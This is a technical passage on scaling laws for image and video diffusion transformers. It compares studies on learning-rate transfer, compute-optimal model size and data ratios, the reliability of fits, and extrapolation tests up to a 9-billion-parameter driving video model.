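The reported loss also depends on how often training samples each noise level. Larger images need more noise to hide their content, so developers usually shift training toward higher noise levels as resolution rises. Under Ge and colleagues' rule, a noise level that would mix image and noise equally at 256 pixels becomes one-third image and two-thirds noise at 512 pixels. The average loss then covers a different set of denoising tasks. Chickering and colleagues rescaled their noise levels in a similar way and concluded that they could not compare losses directly across resolutions.

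The loss depends on the autoencoder because the error is measured in the units of the latent. At $t=1$, for instance, the best possible loss equals the variance of the latents. Two groups using different autoencoders can still compare scaling exponents, or the best model size at a given budget, since neither depends on the absolute level of the loss.

### Learning rates that suit every size

A scaling study compares models as if they differed only in size and data. If all the models share a learning rate that suits only the small ones, the curve also reflects poor tuning of the large ones. Tuning every size separately would take a great deal of compute, so researchers tune a small model and use transfer rules to adjust the settings for larger ones.

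The maximal update parameterisation (µP) adjusts the learning rate and starting weights for a model's width. Each unit in a hidden layer adds up contributions from all the units in the previous layer. If the layers are four times as wide, a training step with the same learning rate changes that sum about four times as much, because the effects of the weight updates add up rather than cancel. µP therefore divides the learning rate of the hidden weights by four and also reduces the variance of their starting values. CompleteP extends the idea to depth. If a model has eight times as many blocks, CompleteP multiplies each block's contribution by one-eighth, which keeps the combined contribution about the same.

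Both rules suit a plain transformer, where most dimensions grow together. Adobe's networks also contain small convolutions, compressed attention layers and expert sub-networks, whose input sizes grow at different rates or stay fixed. HeteroP, Ge and colleagues' version of the rules, calculates a separate width ratio for each group of weights. When their test model is scaled from width 512 and 4 layers to width 2,048 and 32 layers, most hidden weights get a quarter of the base learning rate. The convolution filters cover the same number of cells in both models, so they keep the full rate.

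Ge and colleagues tested HeteroP by training models for 50,000 steps at base learning rates from 0.00005 to 0.003. One set of models varied in width, from 20 million to 1.12 billion active parameters, and another varied in depth, from 4 to 32 layers. With HeteroP, the best base rate stayed near 0.001 in both sets, moving by at most one step on the grid of tested values. Under standard settings, the best rate varied sixfold across widths and fell as networks got deeper, and several runs at high rates became unstable.

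They then refitted their image law to models trained under standard settings, with every model using the learning rate chosen on the small one. The exponent for the best model size rose from 0.505 to 0.588 with the envelope method, and by a similar amount with isoFLOP profiles. Extrapolating the distorted law a thousandfold beyond the data would lead a laboratory to build a model about twice as large as it should be. More runs would not have corrected this, because the penalty for poor tuning changed systematically with model size.

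At 2 billion active parameters, adding HeteroP also cut the compute needed to reach a loss of 0.149 by a factor of 2.4. A poorly tuned model can therefore have the same loss as a well-tuned one trained with less than half the compute.

Chickering and colleagues checked that the best learning rate transferred between their 60-, 120- and 250-million-parameter models, then applied it to models up to eight times larger without another search. They did not study how batch size should grow, which they list as a limitation. For video, *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers* (2024) found that the measured and predicted laws for model size differed by 30 percent when batch size and learning rate were fixed at suboptimal values.

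### Scaling collapse as a check

The shape of the training curves offers another test of a model family. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found that curves from models of different sizes coincide when each is rescaled so that compute and reducible loss both equal 1 at the end of training. They called this scaling collapse.

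The three-term formula explains why. At the best size for a budget, a slight increase in $N$ would reduce the size penalty by exactly as much as the lost tokens would raise the data penalty. This happens when the data penalty is $a/b$ times the size penalty, at every budget. After a fraction $x$ of training, the rescaled loss is therefore

$$\ell(x)=\frac{1+(a/b)\,x^{-b}}{1+a/b}$$

With Ge and colleagues' image exponents, the reducible loss of every compute-optimal model halfway through training should be about 13 percent above its final value, whether the model has 100 million parameters or 10 billion.

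Qiu and colleagues found collapse in small transformers trained on images and chess games, and in simpler networks. Collapse was a sensitive test, because using one learning rate for every width visibly separated the curves even at small sizes where the final losses were almost identical. Subtracting the wrong floor also separated them.

Chickering and colleagues found the same pattern in diffusion training. After the first 15 percent of training, the rescaled curves for models of different sizes differed no more than the curves for runs of one size with different random seeds. They could make that comparison only up to 250 million parameters, because they did not repeat the larger runs. Noisy diffusion curves also make the test easier to pass, since larger differences between sizes can fall within the variation between seeds.

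The collapse of the curves is evidence that the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with model size. Chickering and colleagues also conclude that their family is compute-optimal or nearly so, but the collapse does not establish this. If every model were trained on twice its optimal number of tokens, the data penalty would still be a constant multiple of the size penalty, and the curves would still coincide. The evidence for a ratio of about 200 is the isoFLOP analysis.

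### How a close fit can mislead

Exponents are hard to estimate from a narrow range of compute or data. If the estimated best model size at the largest compute budget is 30 percent too high, the exponent is off by 0.04 when the budgets span a thousandfold range and by 0.11 when they span only a tenfold range. For their video surface fit, Ge and colleagues used only the final checkpoint of each run, and these checkpoints covered about a fivefold range of tokens. Refitting on random subsets of the runs gave an 80 percent interval of 0.47 to 0.80 for the model-size exponent, compared with 0.50 to 0.55 for images.

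One precaution is to use the fitted curves only within the measured range. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) compares how much compute the two kinds of text model need to reach the same loss. It starts from the diffusion model's loss at 10²⁰ FLOPs and finds the compute at which the autoregressive model reached that loss, which is within the measured range. Extending the diffusion curve to the autoregressive model's loss would have meant extrapolating to several times the largest budget measured, where a small error in the exponent changes the answer substantially.

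The choice of formula can matter even more. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law research, refitted published data with the formula from Kaplan's 2020 paper and consistently got one as the best number of data points. *(Mis)Fitting* suggests that missing details in the original paper may be partly to blame.

When the lowest loss is at the edge of the tested range, the true optimum may lie beyond it. Had the isoFLOP example stopped at 250 million parameters, the largest model would have had the lowest loss, and the data would not have shown loss rising again at larger sizes. Ge and colleagues had this problem when they varied the mix of images and videos. Video loss was lowest at one image per video, the most video-heavy mix they tried, so they concluded only that more video helped within that range.

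Profiles that include the minimum but are badly centred can also distort the fit. Czech and colleagues reanalysed the isoFLOP data behind Meta's Llama 3 language model and extrapolated the result to the model's full training budget. The parabolas gave about 60 percent more tokens than a surface fit, an error equivalent to wasting 6.5 percent of the compute. Removing off-centre points and nearly flat profiles eliminated almost all of the difference. Diffusion studies are prone to the same error because their profiles are unusually flat, although a flat profile also means that missing the exact minimum raises the loss only slightly at that budget.

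The loss floor is the least certain part of the fit because no run comes near it. Chickering and colleagues fitted the best loss at each compute budget with a power law plus a constant, which is the floor. They did this once including their 60-million-parameter model and once excluding it. The table shows what the two fits imply at 10²² FLOPs, near the top of their range, and at 10²⁴ FLOPs.

| | Smallest model included | Smallest model excluded |
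|---|---|---|
| Fitted floor | 0.387 | 0.005 |
| Loss at 10²² FLOPs | 0.597 | 0.596 |
| Reducible loss at 10²² FLOPs | 0.209 | 0.590 |
| Loss at 10²⁴ FLOPs | 0.564 | 0.559 |

The predicted losses are nearly identical, even after a hundredfold extrapolation. But the estimated irreducible share of the loss at 10²² FLOPs is about two-thirds when the fit includes the smallest model and almost zero when it doesn't. Keeping the smallest model and dropping the largest raises the irreducible loss again, to 0.46. A laboratory could use any of these fits to forecast its next run, but not to determine how close the models are to the best possible loss. The irreducible loss of 0.005 looks too low, given the error even a perfect network makes on very noisy inputs.

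Xu and colleagues avoid the extrapolation by calculating the floor directly. For a given noisy input, they average the training images, weighting each by how likely it is to have produced that input, and measure the remaining spread around that average. An exact calculation compares every noisy input with every image, so for large datasets they use random subsets that always include the true source image, and correct for its guaranteed inclusion. They applied the method to ImageNet and smaller datasets. The floor for captioned web images, which commercial generators are trained on, is still to be measured.

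## Image models: how large a model and how much data

A laboratory can choose the best model size for a fixed compute budget without knowing the loss floor, because the floor adds the same amount to the loss of every option. The best split between parameters and training tokens depends only on how much loss is added by limited model size and limited training. Three studies measured this split for text-to-image diffusion transformers, and they disagree about both how large the model should be at a given budget and how fast it should grow with compute.

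### A forecast from very small models

Liang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Diffusion Transformers*, fitted the earliest of these laws, which they first posted in 2024. They trained plain transformers on 108 million captioned images at 256 by 256 pixels, using six compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. The networks had between 2 and 15 blocks and were always 64 times as wide as they were deep. Each training example was a single sequence of 256 image tokens, 120 text tokens and one token for the noise level. Their isoFLOP profiles gave the law:

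$$N_{\text{opt}}=0.0009\,C^{0.5681},\qquad D_{\text{opt}}=186.85\,C^{0.4319}$$

With ten times the compute, the best model is 3.7 times larger and trains on 2.7 times as many tokens. The models used to fit this scaling law were very small. The best size it predicts is about 4 million parameters for the smallest compute budget and 42 million for the largest.

Liang and colleagues then tested the law at a budget of 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs, 250 times the largest in the fit. The law gave a model size of 958 million parameters, and their loss formula, $L=2.3943\,C^{-0.0273}$, predicted a loss of 0.633. They trained that model and report that its loss closely matched the prediction, but they don't give the error. They also predicted image quality, using a version of FID based on a different feature network. Their formula predicted that this score would fall from about 91 at the largest fitted budget to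 25, and they describe the prediction as highly accurate.

The test supports the loss curve more strongly than it supports the recommended model size. Under the image formula of Ge and colleagues, a model half or twice the best size for this budget would have a loss only about 0.2 percent higher. Liang and colleagues trained only one model size at this budget, so their result can't show whether 958 million parameters was the best choice.

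They also used their method to compare two ways of giving the model the caption. Tenfold compute lowered the loss by 8.5 percent when the caption went through cross-attention and by 6.1 percent when it was placed in the image sequence. They warn against generalizing from this result, since Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX put text and image in one sequence and, with many other improvements, perform very well.

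### Two larger studies

Chickering and colleagues used far more compute, from about 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOPs. They trained the six ABRA models on DataComp-1B, a public collection of web images, with new captions written by vision-language models. Every run continued to 400 tokens per parameter, past the expected optimum, so that the lowest loss would fall inside the tested range. They doubled the batch size for each doubling of model size, which kept all runs between 180,000 and 200,000 steps.

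The main fit excludes the 60-million-parameter model as an outlier. For the other five models, the best model size grew with the compute budget $C$ as $C^{0.495}$, and the best number of tokens as $C^{0.505}$. The ratio therefore stays near 200 tokens per parameter at every budget, about ten times the Chinchilla figure for language. Leaving out any one of the five models gives an estimate between 188 and 207.

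Ge and colleagues' 36 image runs covered 29 active model sizes and compute budgets from about 10¹⁷ to 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The best model size grew as compute to the power of 0.481, 0.505 or 0.516, depending on the estimator, so model size and data again grew at close to the same rate.

The table shows what each law implies at two compute budgets. It counts only image tokens and measures compute as each study does. ABRA's method gives a higher figure than $6ND$.

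| Study | Image size (pixels) | Model-size exponent | Best model at 10²¹ FLOPs | Image tokens per parameter at 10²¹ | Best model at 10²⁴ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 256 | 0.568 | 0.77 billion | 195 | 39 billion |
| Chickering and colleagues | 512 | 0.495 | 0.75 billion | 201 | 23 billion |
| Ge and colleagues (surface fit) | 256 | 0.516 | 1.43 billion active | 81 | 51 billion active |

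The last column extrapolates all three laws, by a factor of 100 for ABRA and more than 100,000 for Liang and colleagues.

The two studies with clearly different exponents imply almost the same model size at 10²¹ FLOPs, because their lines cross near that budget and separate above it. Chickering and colleagues warn that the older law would leave the largest models undertrained, and at 10²⁴ FLOPs it does give only about 76 image tokens per parameter. But the two studies with similar exponents imply model sizes that differ about twofold at both budgets. An exponent describes only how fast the best size grows with compute, so a laboratory also needs the line's starting point to choose a model size.

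### Why the exponents differ

Part of the difference could be chance. The budgets used by Liang and colleagues span only a factor of 60, so a modest error at one end changes the slope of the fitted line. If their best size at 10¹⁷ FLOPs were 30 percent too low, a straight-line fit through the six budgets would overstate the exponent by about 0.07, which is the entire gap. They also report that 10¹⁷ FLOPs was the only budget where the parabola did not fit the losses closely. Small scale alone is a less convincing explanation, because the runs of Ge and colleagues start just as low and still give an exponent of 0.505 by the envelope method. However, a fit spanning four orders of magnitude could miss a change in slope at its lower end.

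Tuning is the best-supported explanation. Liang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001 for every model and 1,024 images per batch at every budget. Using a single learning rate distorted the law of Ge and colleagues, raising their exponent to between 0.58 and 0.59, close to the disputed 0.568. Poor tuning can therefore produce an error of the right size, but this doesn't show that it did so here, because the direction of the error depends on which model sizes the shared rate suits, and nobody has measured that for the older family. Liang and colleagues list better-adapted settings as a way to reduce systematic bias in their curves.

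They also smoothed the training loss with a running average, which lags behind a falling curve and so overstates the loss early in training. The lag is worst for large models on small budgets, because they train for so few steps. At 10¹⁷ FLOPs, the deepest network took only about 250. The lag would make large models look worse at small budgets and push the exponent up. But the average covered only about ten steps, and models near the best size trained for several thousand, so the effect on the minimum should be small.

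Noise in the loss may matter more than the lag. Excluding the smallest model changes ABRA's model-size exponent only from 0.49 to 0.50 with the averaged network's loss, but from 0.40 to 0.54 with the raw training loss. The second change is larger than the disagreement between the studies.

How parameters are counted explains little. Chickering and colleagues found that including or excluding the input and output layers changed their best ratio by less than 3 percent. Liang and colleagues count text tokens, which multiplies every $D$ by the same factor and so does not change the exponent. They also include the pairwise cost of attention, which adds about 22 percent to the compute of the smallest of their best models and 10 percent to that of the largest. Leaving it out would lower the exponent by only about 0.01. Network design could account for a little more, since their cross-attention networks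 had an exponent of 0.54.

Growing model size and data at the same rate is the better working assumption, because two laboratories found this pattern with very different architectures. Both also adjusted the learning rate for model size and covered much wider ranges of compute.

### Why images need so many tokens

The high ratio may have more to do with images than with diffusion. Chickering and colleagues cite work by Xinchen Yan and colleagues on models that generate images one pixel at a time, without diffusion. Those models needed roughly 200 to 400 tokens per parameter. Neighbouring parts of an image are often similar, so a typical image token probably carries less new information than a text token, and a model would need to process more of them to learn as much.

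If that is right, the ratio should rise with resolution, because each token covers a smaller, more predictable part of the scene. Chickering and colleagues tested this by training models with 120 to 500 million parameters at four image sizes. The last column below converts their results into the number of images, including repeats, that a 500-million-parameter model would process.

| Image size (pixels per side) | Tokens per image | Best tokens per parameter | Images processed |
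|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 165 | 322 million |
| 384 | 576 | 202 | 175 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 235 | 115 million |
| 768 | 2,304 | 247 | 54 million |

From the smallest image size to the largest, the optimal number of training tokens rises by half, while the optimal number of images falls by a factor of six. Chickering and colleagues conclude that compute, not the supply of images, limits training at high resolution.

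The trend is more reliable than the individual values. The models were too small for the data to determine the exponents, so the researchers assumed equal growth. Their result at 512 pixels was 235, but their main set of models gave 199 at the same resolution, and that gap is larger than the difference between 512 and 768 pixels. They also shifted training toward noisier inputs as the images grew, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of resolution and noise.

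The figure of 200 is the ratio that minimises loss. FID and other quality scores have different optima.

### What it costs to miss the best ratio

Chickering and colleagues describe overtraining, which means training a smaller model on more data than is optimal for a fixed training budget, as "nearly free". Doubling the optimal number of tokens per parameter, with a correspondingly smaller model, raised ABRA's loss by less than 0.5 percent. The same doubling raised loss by about 4 percent for the largest language model in a set trained by Samir Gadre and colleagues, which Chickering and colleagues put at nearly 20 times the increase for diffusion.

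The loss penalty from overtraining is small in percentage terms but takes noticeably more compute to recover, because ten times the compute lowers ABRA's loss by only about 3 percent. Recovering a penalty of 0.5 percent would take about 40 percent more compute, and recovering 0.2 percent would take about 15 percent more. Overtraining can still be worthwhile for a model that will generate millions of pictures.

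In the ABRA runs, training on too few tokens did much more damage than training on too many. Chickering and colleagues advise anyone unsure of the optimum to choose a smaller model and more data. The three-term formula does not predict this asymmetry. With the constants from Ge and colleagues and a budget of 10²¹ FLOPs, doubling or halving the best ratio of data to model size raises the loss by about 0.06 percent, and a tenfold error in either direction raises it by about 0.7 percent.

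Some of the damage may come from measuring the loss on averaged weights, which reflect roughly the last 10,000 steps. The ABRA runs reached 400 tokens per parameter after about 190,000 steps, so they passed 20 tokens per parameter after about 9,500. If the average began with the untrained network, the untrained weights would still make up nearly two-fifths of it then, but less than 1 percent at 100 tokens per parameter. This would inflate the loss of the most undertrained checkpoints but matter little near the optimum.

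### A hundred times more compute

The image formula from Ge and colleagues shows what a large increase in budget would buy:

$$L(N,D)=0.126+\frac{5.28}{N^{0.315}}+\frac{33.8}{D^{0.336}}$$

Suppose a laboratory has trained a model with 1 billion active parameters on 200 billion image tokens, and now makes both ten times larger.

| | Current model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 1 billion | 10 billion |
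| Image tokens | 200 billion | 2 trillion |
| Compute ($6ND$) | 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs | 1.2 × 10²³ FLOPs |
| Penalty for finite size | 0.0077 | 0.0037 |
| Penalty for finite training | 0.0054 | 0.0025 |
| Reducible loss | 0.0131 | 0.0062 |
| Total loss | 0.1391 | 0.1322 |

The reducible loss again falls by about half (53 percent), and the total loss by only 5 percent. The current model is within the compute range that Ge and colleagues measured. The estimate for the larger one is extrapolated to about 55 times their biggest training budget and a network two and a half times the size of the largest in their published family.

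If model size and data always grow in the best proportion, the reducible loss falls as $C^{-0.163}$, so each halving takes about 71 times more compute. Under this formula, unlimited compute would reduce the current model's total loss by only 9.4 percent. The formula doesn't predict which errors would disappear, so it can't be used to tell how much of the change a viewer would notice.

### Eighty tokens per parameter or two hundred

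The current model in that example has 200 tokens per parameter, which is ABRA's ratio. It is not the best choice under this formula. At the optimum, where the data penalty is $a/b$ times the size penalty, the formula gives

$$0.315\cdot\frac{5.28}{N^{0.315}}=0.336\cdot\frac{33.8}{D^{0.336}},\qquad ND=\frac{C}{6}$$

and substituting $D=C/(6N)$ leaves a single equation for the model size:

$$N^{0.651}=0.1464\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{0.336}$$

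For $C=10^{21}$ FLOPs, the solution is 1.43 billion active parameters and 117 billion tokens, or 81 tokens per active parameter. The ratio falls slowly as compute grows, from 94 at $10^{19}$ FLOPs to 70 at $10^{23}$.

Resolution explains some of the gap, since Ge and colleagues trained on 256-pixel images and ABRA's own figure at that size is 165 tokens per parameter. The expert layers in Ge and colleagues' networks make the rest harder to explain. These networks store about five times as many parameters as they use on each token, and the extra capacity lowers the loss at a given active size. If being small raises the loss less, the optimum should move toward smaller networks and more data, but Ge and colleagues found the opposite. Dividing by all the stored parameters would give about 16 tokens per parameter. This is close to the Chinchilla figure, but the similarity means little because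 Chinchilla used every parameter on every token.

The choice of loss doesn't explain the difference either. Ge and colleagues fitted the raw training loss, and in ABRA the raw loss gave a higher ratio than the averaged loss did.

A more plausible cause is the mix of noise levels. About half of ABRA's training examples were at least 87 percent noise, while Ge and colleagues concentrated theirs on intermediate levels. Since ABRA's loss scaled differently in each noise band, giving some bands more weight could shift the best ratio. The shapes of the networks differed too. Liang and colleagues found that mixing networks with different width-to-depth ratios obscured the trend in loss. The width-to-depth ratio varies about fourfold among the configurations Ge and colleagues list. No study has changed these factors one at a time.

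For someone planning a training run, the disagreement matters less than it seems. At 10²¹ FLOPs, training at 200 tokens per parameter instead of 81 raises the loss under this formula by 0.1 percent, less than the formula's median error of 0.19 percent. Making up the difference would take about 7 percent more compute, but the model would be about a third smaller and need less compute to run.

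## Video models: how well the fitted laws predict larger runs

Training a video model takes more compute than training an image model, so an accurate forecast matters more. As with the image laws, a single large run can test a predicted loss, but testing a recommended model size requires training several sizes on the same compute budget. None of the studies below did this for video models at a budget beyond its fitted range.

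### Three early attempts

Three groups published scaling experiments for video generators in 2024. The most careful tests are in *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers*, by Yuanyang Yin and colleagues at the Chinese video company Kuaishou and two universities. They trained models of 17 to 260 million parameters on 2 to 12 billion tokens. Each clip had 17 frames of 256 by 256 pixels, or 1,280 tokens, only a quarter more than a single ABRA image.

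Yin and colleagues found video models more sensitive than language models to batch size and learning rate, so they fitted laws for those two settings first:

$$B_{\text{opt}}=21{,}797\,D^{0.808}N^{0.191},\qquad \eta_{\text{opt}}=0.0002\,D^{-0.045}N^{-0.162}$$

Here $B_{\text{opt}}$ is the best batch size in tokens, $\eta_{\text{opt}}$ is the best learning rate, and $N$ and $D$ are in billions. A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of how to adjust the weights, but it leaves fewer steps for the same number of tokens. A longer run can use larger batches and still take enough steps, so doubling the training tokens raises the best batch size by 75 percent. Doubling the model size raises it by only 14 percent and lowers the best learning rate by 11 percent.

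To check these formulas, they searched a grid of settings for a model with 1.07 billion parameters, four times as many as the largest model in the fit. The predicted settings gave the lowest losses. They also forecast the loss of two larger runs, with errors of 0.03 percent for the 1.07-billion-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens and 0.15 percent for a 0.72-billion-parameter model trained on 140 billion tokens. The second run used about 30 times the compute needed to train a 260-million-parameter model on 12 billion tokens.

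Errors this small make the predictions look more accurate than they are, because most of the loss is irreducible. Yin and colleagues repeated the exercise for still images, predicting a loss of 0.641 and measuring 0.634, an error of 1.2 percent. But the fitted irreducible loss was 0.618, so the reducible part was about a third smaller than predicted. An error of 0.15 percent in the total loss could likewise be several percent of the reducible part.

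With tuned batch sizes and learning rates, the best model size in this study grew as $C^{0.41}$, where $C$ is training compute. When Yin and colleagues instead used one batch size and learning rate for every run, the exponent rose to 0.52. At 10²² FLOPs, the best model size predicted from the tuned runs is about 40 percent smaller than the one predicted from the runs with fixed settings.

Tencent used its law to choose the size of a product. For *HunyuanVideo*, it trained seven models of 92 million to 6.6 billion parameters on 256-pixel images. It then continued training on video, starting each size from its best image checkpoint. The lower envelopes of the loss curves gave

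$$\text{images: } N_{\text{opt}}\propto C^{0.563},\; D_{\text{opt}}\propto C^{0.433}\qquad \text{video: } N_{\text{opt}}\propto C^{0.362},\; D_{\text{opt}}\propto C^{0.629}$$

Tencent chose 13 billion parameters after also considering the cost of training and running the model. Using the published constants, that size is optimal at about 6 × 10²² FLOPs and 740 billion tokens under the image law, and at about 7 × 10²² FLOPs and 920 billion tokens under the video law. These token counts apply only to the first, low-resolution stage of image and video training. Tencent left scaling across later, higher-resolution stages to future work.

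The 13-billion-parameter model is twice as large as any in the fit, but Tencent published no predicted loss to compare with the model's result. The models in the fit used an older diffusion objective and received captions through cross-attention, while the final model uses flow matching and processes text and video tokens together in its later blocks. Tencent did not show that the fitted exponents still apply after these changes, although they may.

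Meta borrowed more directly from language modelling in *Movie Gen* (2024), which describes a 30-billion-parameter video generator built on the transformer block of Llama 3, Meta's language model. Meta had found no detailed account of scaling a diffusion transformer to very large sizes, whereas Llama's scaling was well documented. In a test with 5-billion-parameter models, viewers also preferred the overall quality of videos made with the Llama-style block to those made with a standard diffusion transformer block, by 18.6 percentage points (preferences for minus preferences against). The two blocks differed only in details such as normalisation and activation functions.

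Meta then compared models of 5, 9, 17 and 30 billion parameters at budgets from 10²² to 1.7 × 10²² FLOPs. The best model sizes were close to those predicted by the Llama 3 scaling law, and Meta concluded that this law, fitted to language models, could be a reasonable guide for media generators. The evidence is weak because the largest budget was only 1.7 times the smallest. Over so narrow a range, overestimating the best size at one end by 30 percent would shift the exponent relating model size to compute by about 0.5.

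The comparison also covered only the first training stage, on 256-pixel still images. Meta used most of its compute later, on 768-pixel video with up to 73,000 tokens per clip. Its published batch sizes and clip lengths imply a total of roughly 1 to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, around a hundred times the largest budget in the comparison. Yin and colleagues' law gives a model size of about 2.1 billion parameters at 10²² FLOPs, less than half the size of the smallest model Meta tried.

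### Video models trained from scratch

Ge and colleagues trained their video models without an image model as a starting point. They used 30 runs of up to 9.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs on five-second clips at 180p, a resolution of about 180 lines. Their three estimators gave model-size exponents of 0.564, 0.555 and 0.544, compared with 0.48 to 0.52 for images. The fitted loss was

$$L(N,D)=0.124+\frac{8.07}{N^{0.330}}+\frac{145.2}{D^{0.394}}$$

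with $N$ again counting active parameters. The median error on held-out runs was 0.49 percent, against 0.22 percent for images.

Taken at face value, the exponents mean that extra compute for video should go slightly more to model size than to data. Ge and colleagues suggest this is because a video model has more to represent, including moving objects, camera motion and the correspondence between frames. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

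In practice, the video formula differs little from the image formula. At 10²¹ FLOPs, it gives a recommended size of 1.46 billion active parameters and about 78 tokens per parameter, nearly the same as the image formula's 1.43 billion and 81. At 10²⁴ FLOPs, the recommended size is about 63 billion active parameters for video and 51 billion for images.

The estimate is also very uncertain, with an 80 percent interval of 0.47 to 0.80 for the video exponent. After a thousandfold extrapolation from the same starting point, the best model sizes at the two ends of that interval would differ by a factor of about ten. Ge and colleagues therefore treat the surface fit as support for the direction of the shift but not its size. Even the direction is tentative, since the interval includes an equal split and all three estimators use the same runs.

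The final model has 2 billion active parameters, which is within the range of model sizes used to fit the law. It shows that the recipe works, but it doesn't test the law at a larger scale.

### Why the video exponents disagree

Tencent's exponent for model size is 0.36 and Ge and colleagues' is 0.55, so the two laws lead to quite different training plans. With ten times the compute, Tencent's law gives a video model 2.3 times larger, trained on 4.3 times as many tokens. Ge and colleagues' law gives a model about 3.6 times larger, trained on about 2.8 times as much data.

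Starting from image models probably flattened the line relating best model size to compute. Tencent's larger video models started from image checkpoints that had received more training compute than those of the smaller models. This head start would make large models look better at small video budgets, where video training has had little time to make up the difference. The exponent of 0.41 from Yin and colleagues fits this explanation, since they also started from an image model.

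Poor tuning is a less likely explanation for Tencent's low exponent. Tencent used consistent settings across its image models, but using one setting for every model raised the exponent in both studies that measured the effect.

Each law could be right for its own situation. A laboratory that already has a strong image model needs to know how to spend additional compute on video, which is a different problem from starting from nothing. A law fitted to one case may predict the other poorly.

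### How many images to mix with the videos

Most video generators also train on still images, which are more plentiful and take less compute to process. Ge and colleagues varied the ratio in their scaling experiment, training models of 50 million to 2 billion parameters with one to five images per video. They measured image loss and video loss separately at eight compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

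For image loss, the best mix moved from about four images per video at the smallest budget to about three at the largest. For video loss, it stayed at one image per video, the edge of the tested range. The best ratio overall depends on how much a developer values each kind of output.

The image-heavy mixes look more extreme when measured in samples than in tokens. One of these clips contains nearly 20 times as many tokens as a 256-pixel image, so with four images per clip, video still supplies about four-fifths of the visual tokens. Ge and colleagues also found that, near the optimum, varying the mix changed the loss far less than varying the model size.

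The experiments by Ge and colleagues cover only a tenfold range of compute, and all of them trained on both images and videos from the beginning. Meta trained on images alone first, then used about one image for every ten videos, a ratio well outside the range in those experiments.

### A forecast for a 9-billion-parameter driving model

The largest published extrapolation in model size comes from Valeo, a French maker of car parts. In August 2026, Besnier, Cao and colleagues reported more than 200 training runs in *How Far Can 5.500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, with models of 1.6 million to 1.1 billion parameters. They trained from scratch because they suspected that starting from pretrained models could bias the measured scaling.

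The data consisted of 5,500 hours of video from cars in 28 countries. Each training clip lasted 2.5 seconds and had 25 frames of 320 by 416 pixels. The model took the first frame as input and generated the rest.

To measure the effect of size, Besnier and colleagues trained 72 models, each on 10 million clips including repeats. They kept the best result for each of 11 sizes and fitted

$$L(N)=0.0595+0.1041\,N^{-0.2125}$$

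with $N$ in millions of parameters. The table compares some measured losses with the formula.

| Parameters | Measured loss | Loss from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 million | 0.1528 | 0.1537 |
| 19.7 million | 0.1153 | 0.1148 |
| 135 million | 0.0967 | 0.0962 |
| 447 million | 0.0886 | 0.0880 |
| 1.14 billion | 0.0828 | 0.0828 |
| 9 billion | 0.0781 | 0.0746 |

The fit excluded the 9-billion-parameter model, which was the largest that a machine with four GPUs could train and about eight times the size of the next largest. This model also saw 12 million clips, so the formula's prediction of 0.0746, which assumes 10 million, is slightly too easy to meet.

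Besnier and colleagues also fitted a law to the best loss at each compute budget. It predicted a loss of 0.0753 for the 9-billion-parameter run, and the measured loss was within 3.6 percent of that. They take this as evidence that laws fitted to models below 1.1 billion parameters remain accurate to a few percent at 9 billion.

The fitted law predicted the total loss reasonably well, but it predicted the improvement much less accurately. Going from 1.14 to 9 billion parameters was forecast to lower the loss by 0.0082, but the loss fell by 0.0047, less than three-fifths of that, even with the extra clips. According to the compute law, reaching a loss of 0.0781 should have taken only about 40 percent of the compute used.

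The result therefore meets one definition of saturation, a loss that falls more slowly than the fitted law predicts, but it is weak evidence of a real slowdown. The large model became unstable, and Besnier and colleagues cut its learning rate tenfold after 3.2 million clips. They think this probably explains the gap. Selection may also have contributed, because the fit used the best of several runs at each smaller size, while the large model had only one full run. They recommend adding models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, which would help show whether the slowdown is gradual or specific to this run.

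They also note that a curve fitted to the large model's training loss levels off at 0.0748, within 1 percent of the forecast. This agreement doesn't confirm the forecast, because 0.0748 is the estimated loss after unlimited training and the forecast was for about 10 million clips.

Most quality scores improved as the loss fell. When the model grew from 1.1 to 9 billion parameters, FID fell from 5.61 to 4.91, but one of the two scores that compare whole clips got slightly worse.

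### Longer training or a larger model

Besnier and colleagues fitted a separate training curve for each size. For the 1.1-billion-parameter model, it was

$$L(D)=0.078+0.0050\,D^{-0.712}$$

with $D$ in tens of millions of clips. The average exponent across sizes was 0.74, far higher than the 0.21 for model size. They conclude that longer training is the fastest way to improve a model of fixed size, while larger budgets still favour larger models.

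A steep exponent means the penalty for limited training shrinks quickly, so more training may soon bring little gain. At 10 million clips, doubling the training of the 1.1-billion-parameter model would lower its loss by about 0.0019, while doubling its size instead would lower it by about 0.0032 for roughly the same compute.

### Repeating the same footage

Driving footage is harder to collect in bulk than general video, partly because of privacy rules. To test whether their 5,500 hours of footage were already limiting the models' performance, Besnier and colleagues trained the 135-million-parameter model on a fixed number of clips drawn from smaller and smaller pools.

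Training on the full collection of 12.5 million clips gave a loss of 0.0939. Cutting the collection to 1% of its size, or 55 hours, raised the loss only to 0.0980, although the model then saw each clip about 200 times. The loss rose sharply when the collection was cut to 5.5 hours and the model saw each clip nearly 2,000 times.

Besnier and colleagues suggest that diffusion training tolerates repeated data because every pass draws new noise and a new noise level. The network never receives quite the same input twice, whereas a language model is trained to predict the same next word each time a sentence is repeated. They did not isolate this mechanism in an experiment.

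They describe repetition below about 200 passes as harmless, which slightly overstates the result. According to the size formula, a rise of 0.0041 is equivalent to shrinking the model from 135 million to about 80 million parameters. The rise is still small given that 99 percent of the footage was removed.

Repeated footage might hurt a larger model more, because it has more capacity to memorise individual clips. Besnier and colleagues expect new data to matter again as models grow and train for longer. They did not repeat the experiment at 9 billion parameters, where the model went through the full collection only about twice. The results suggest that a shortage of unique footage did not cause the missed forecast, but they can't rule it out.

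### How far the tests reach

The table lists the published video models that were larger than any in the fit used to plan or predict them.

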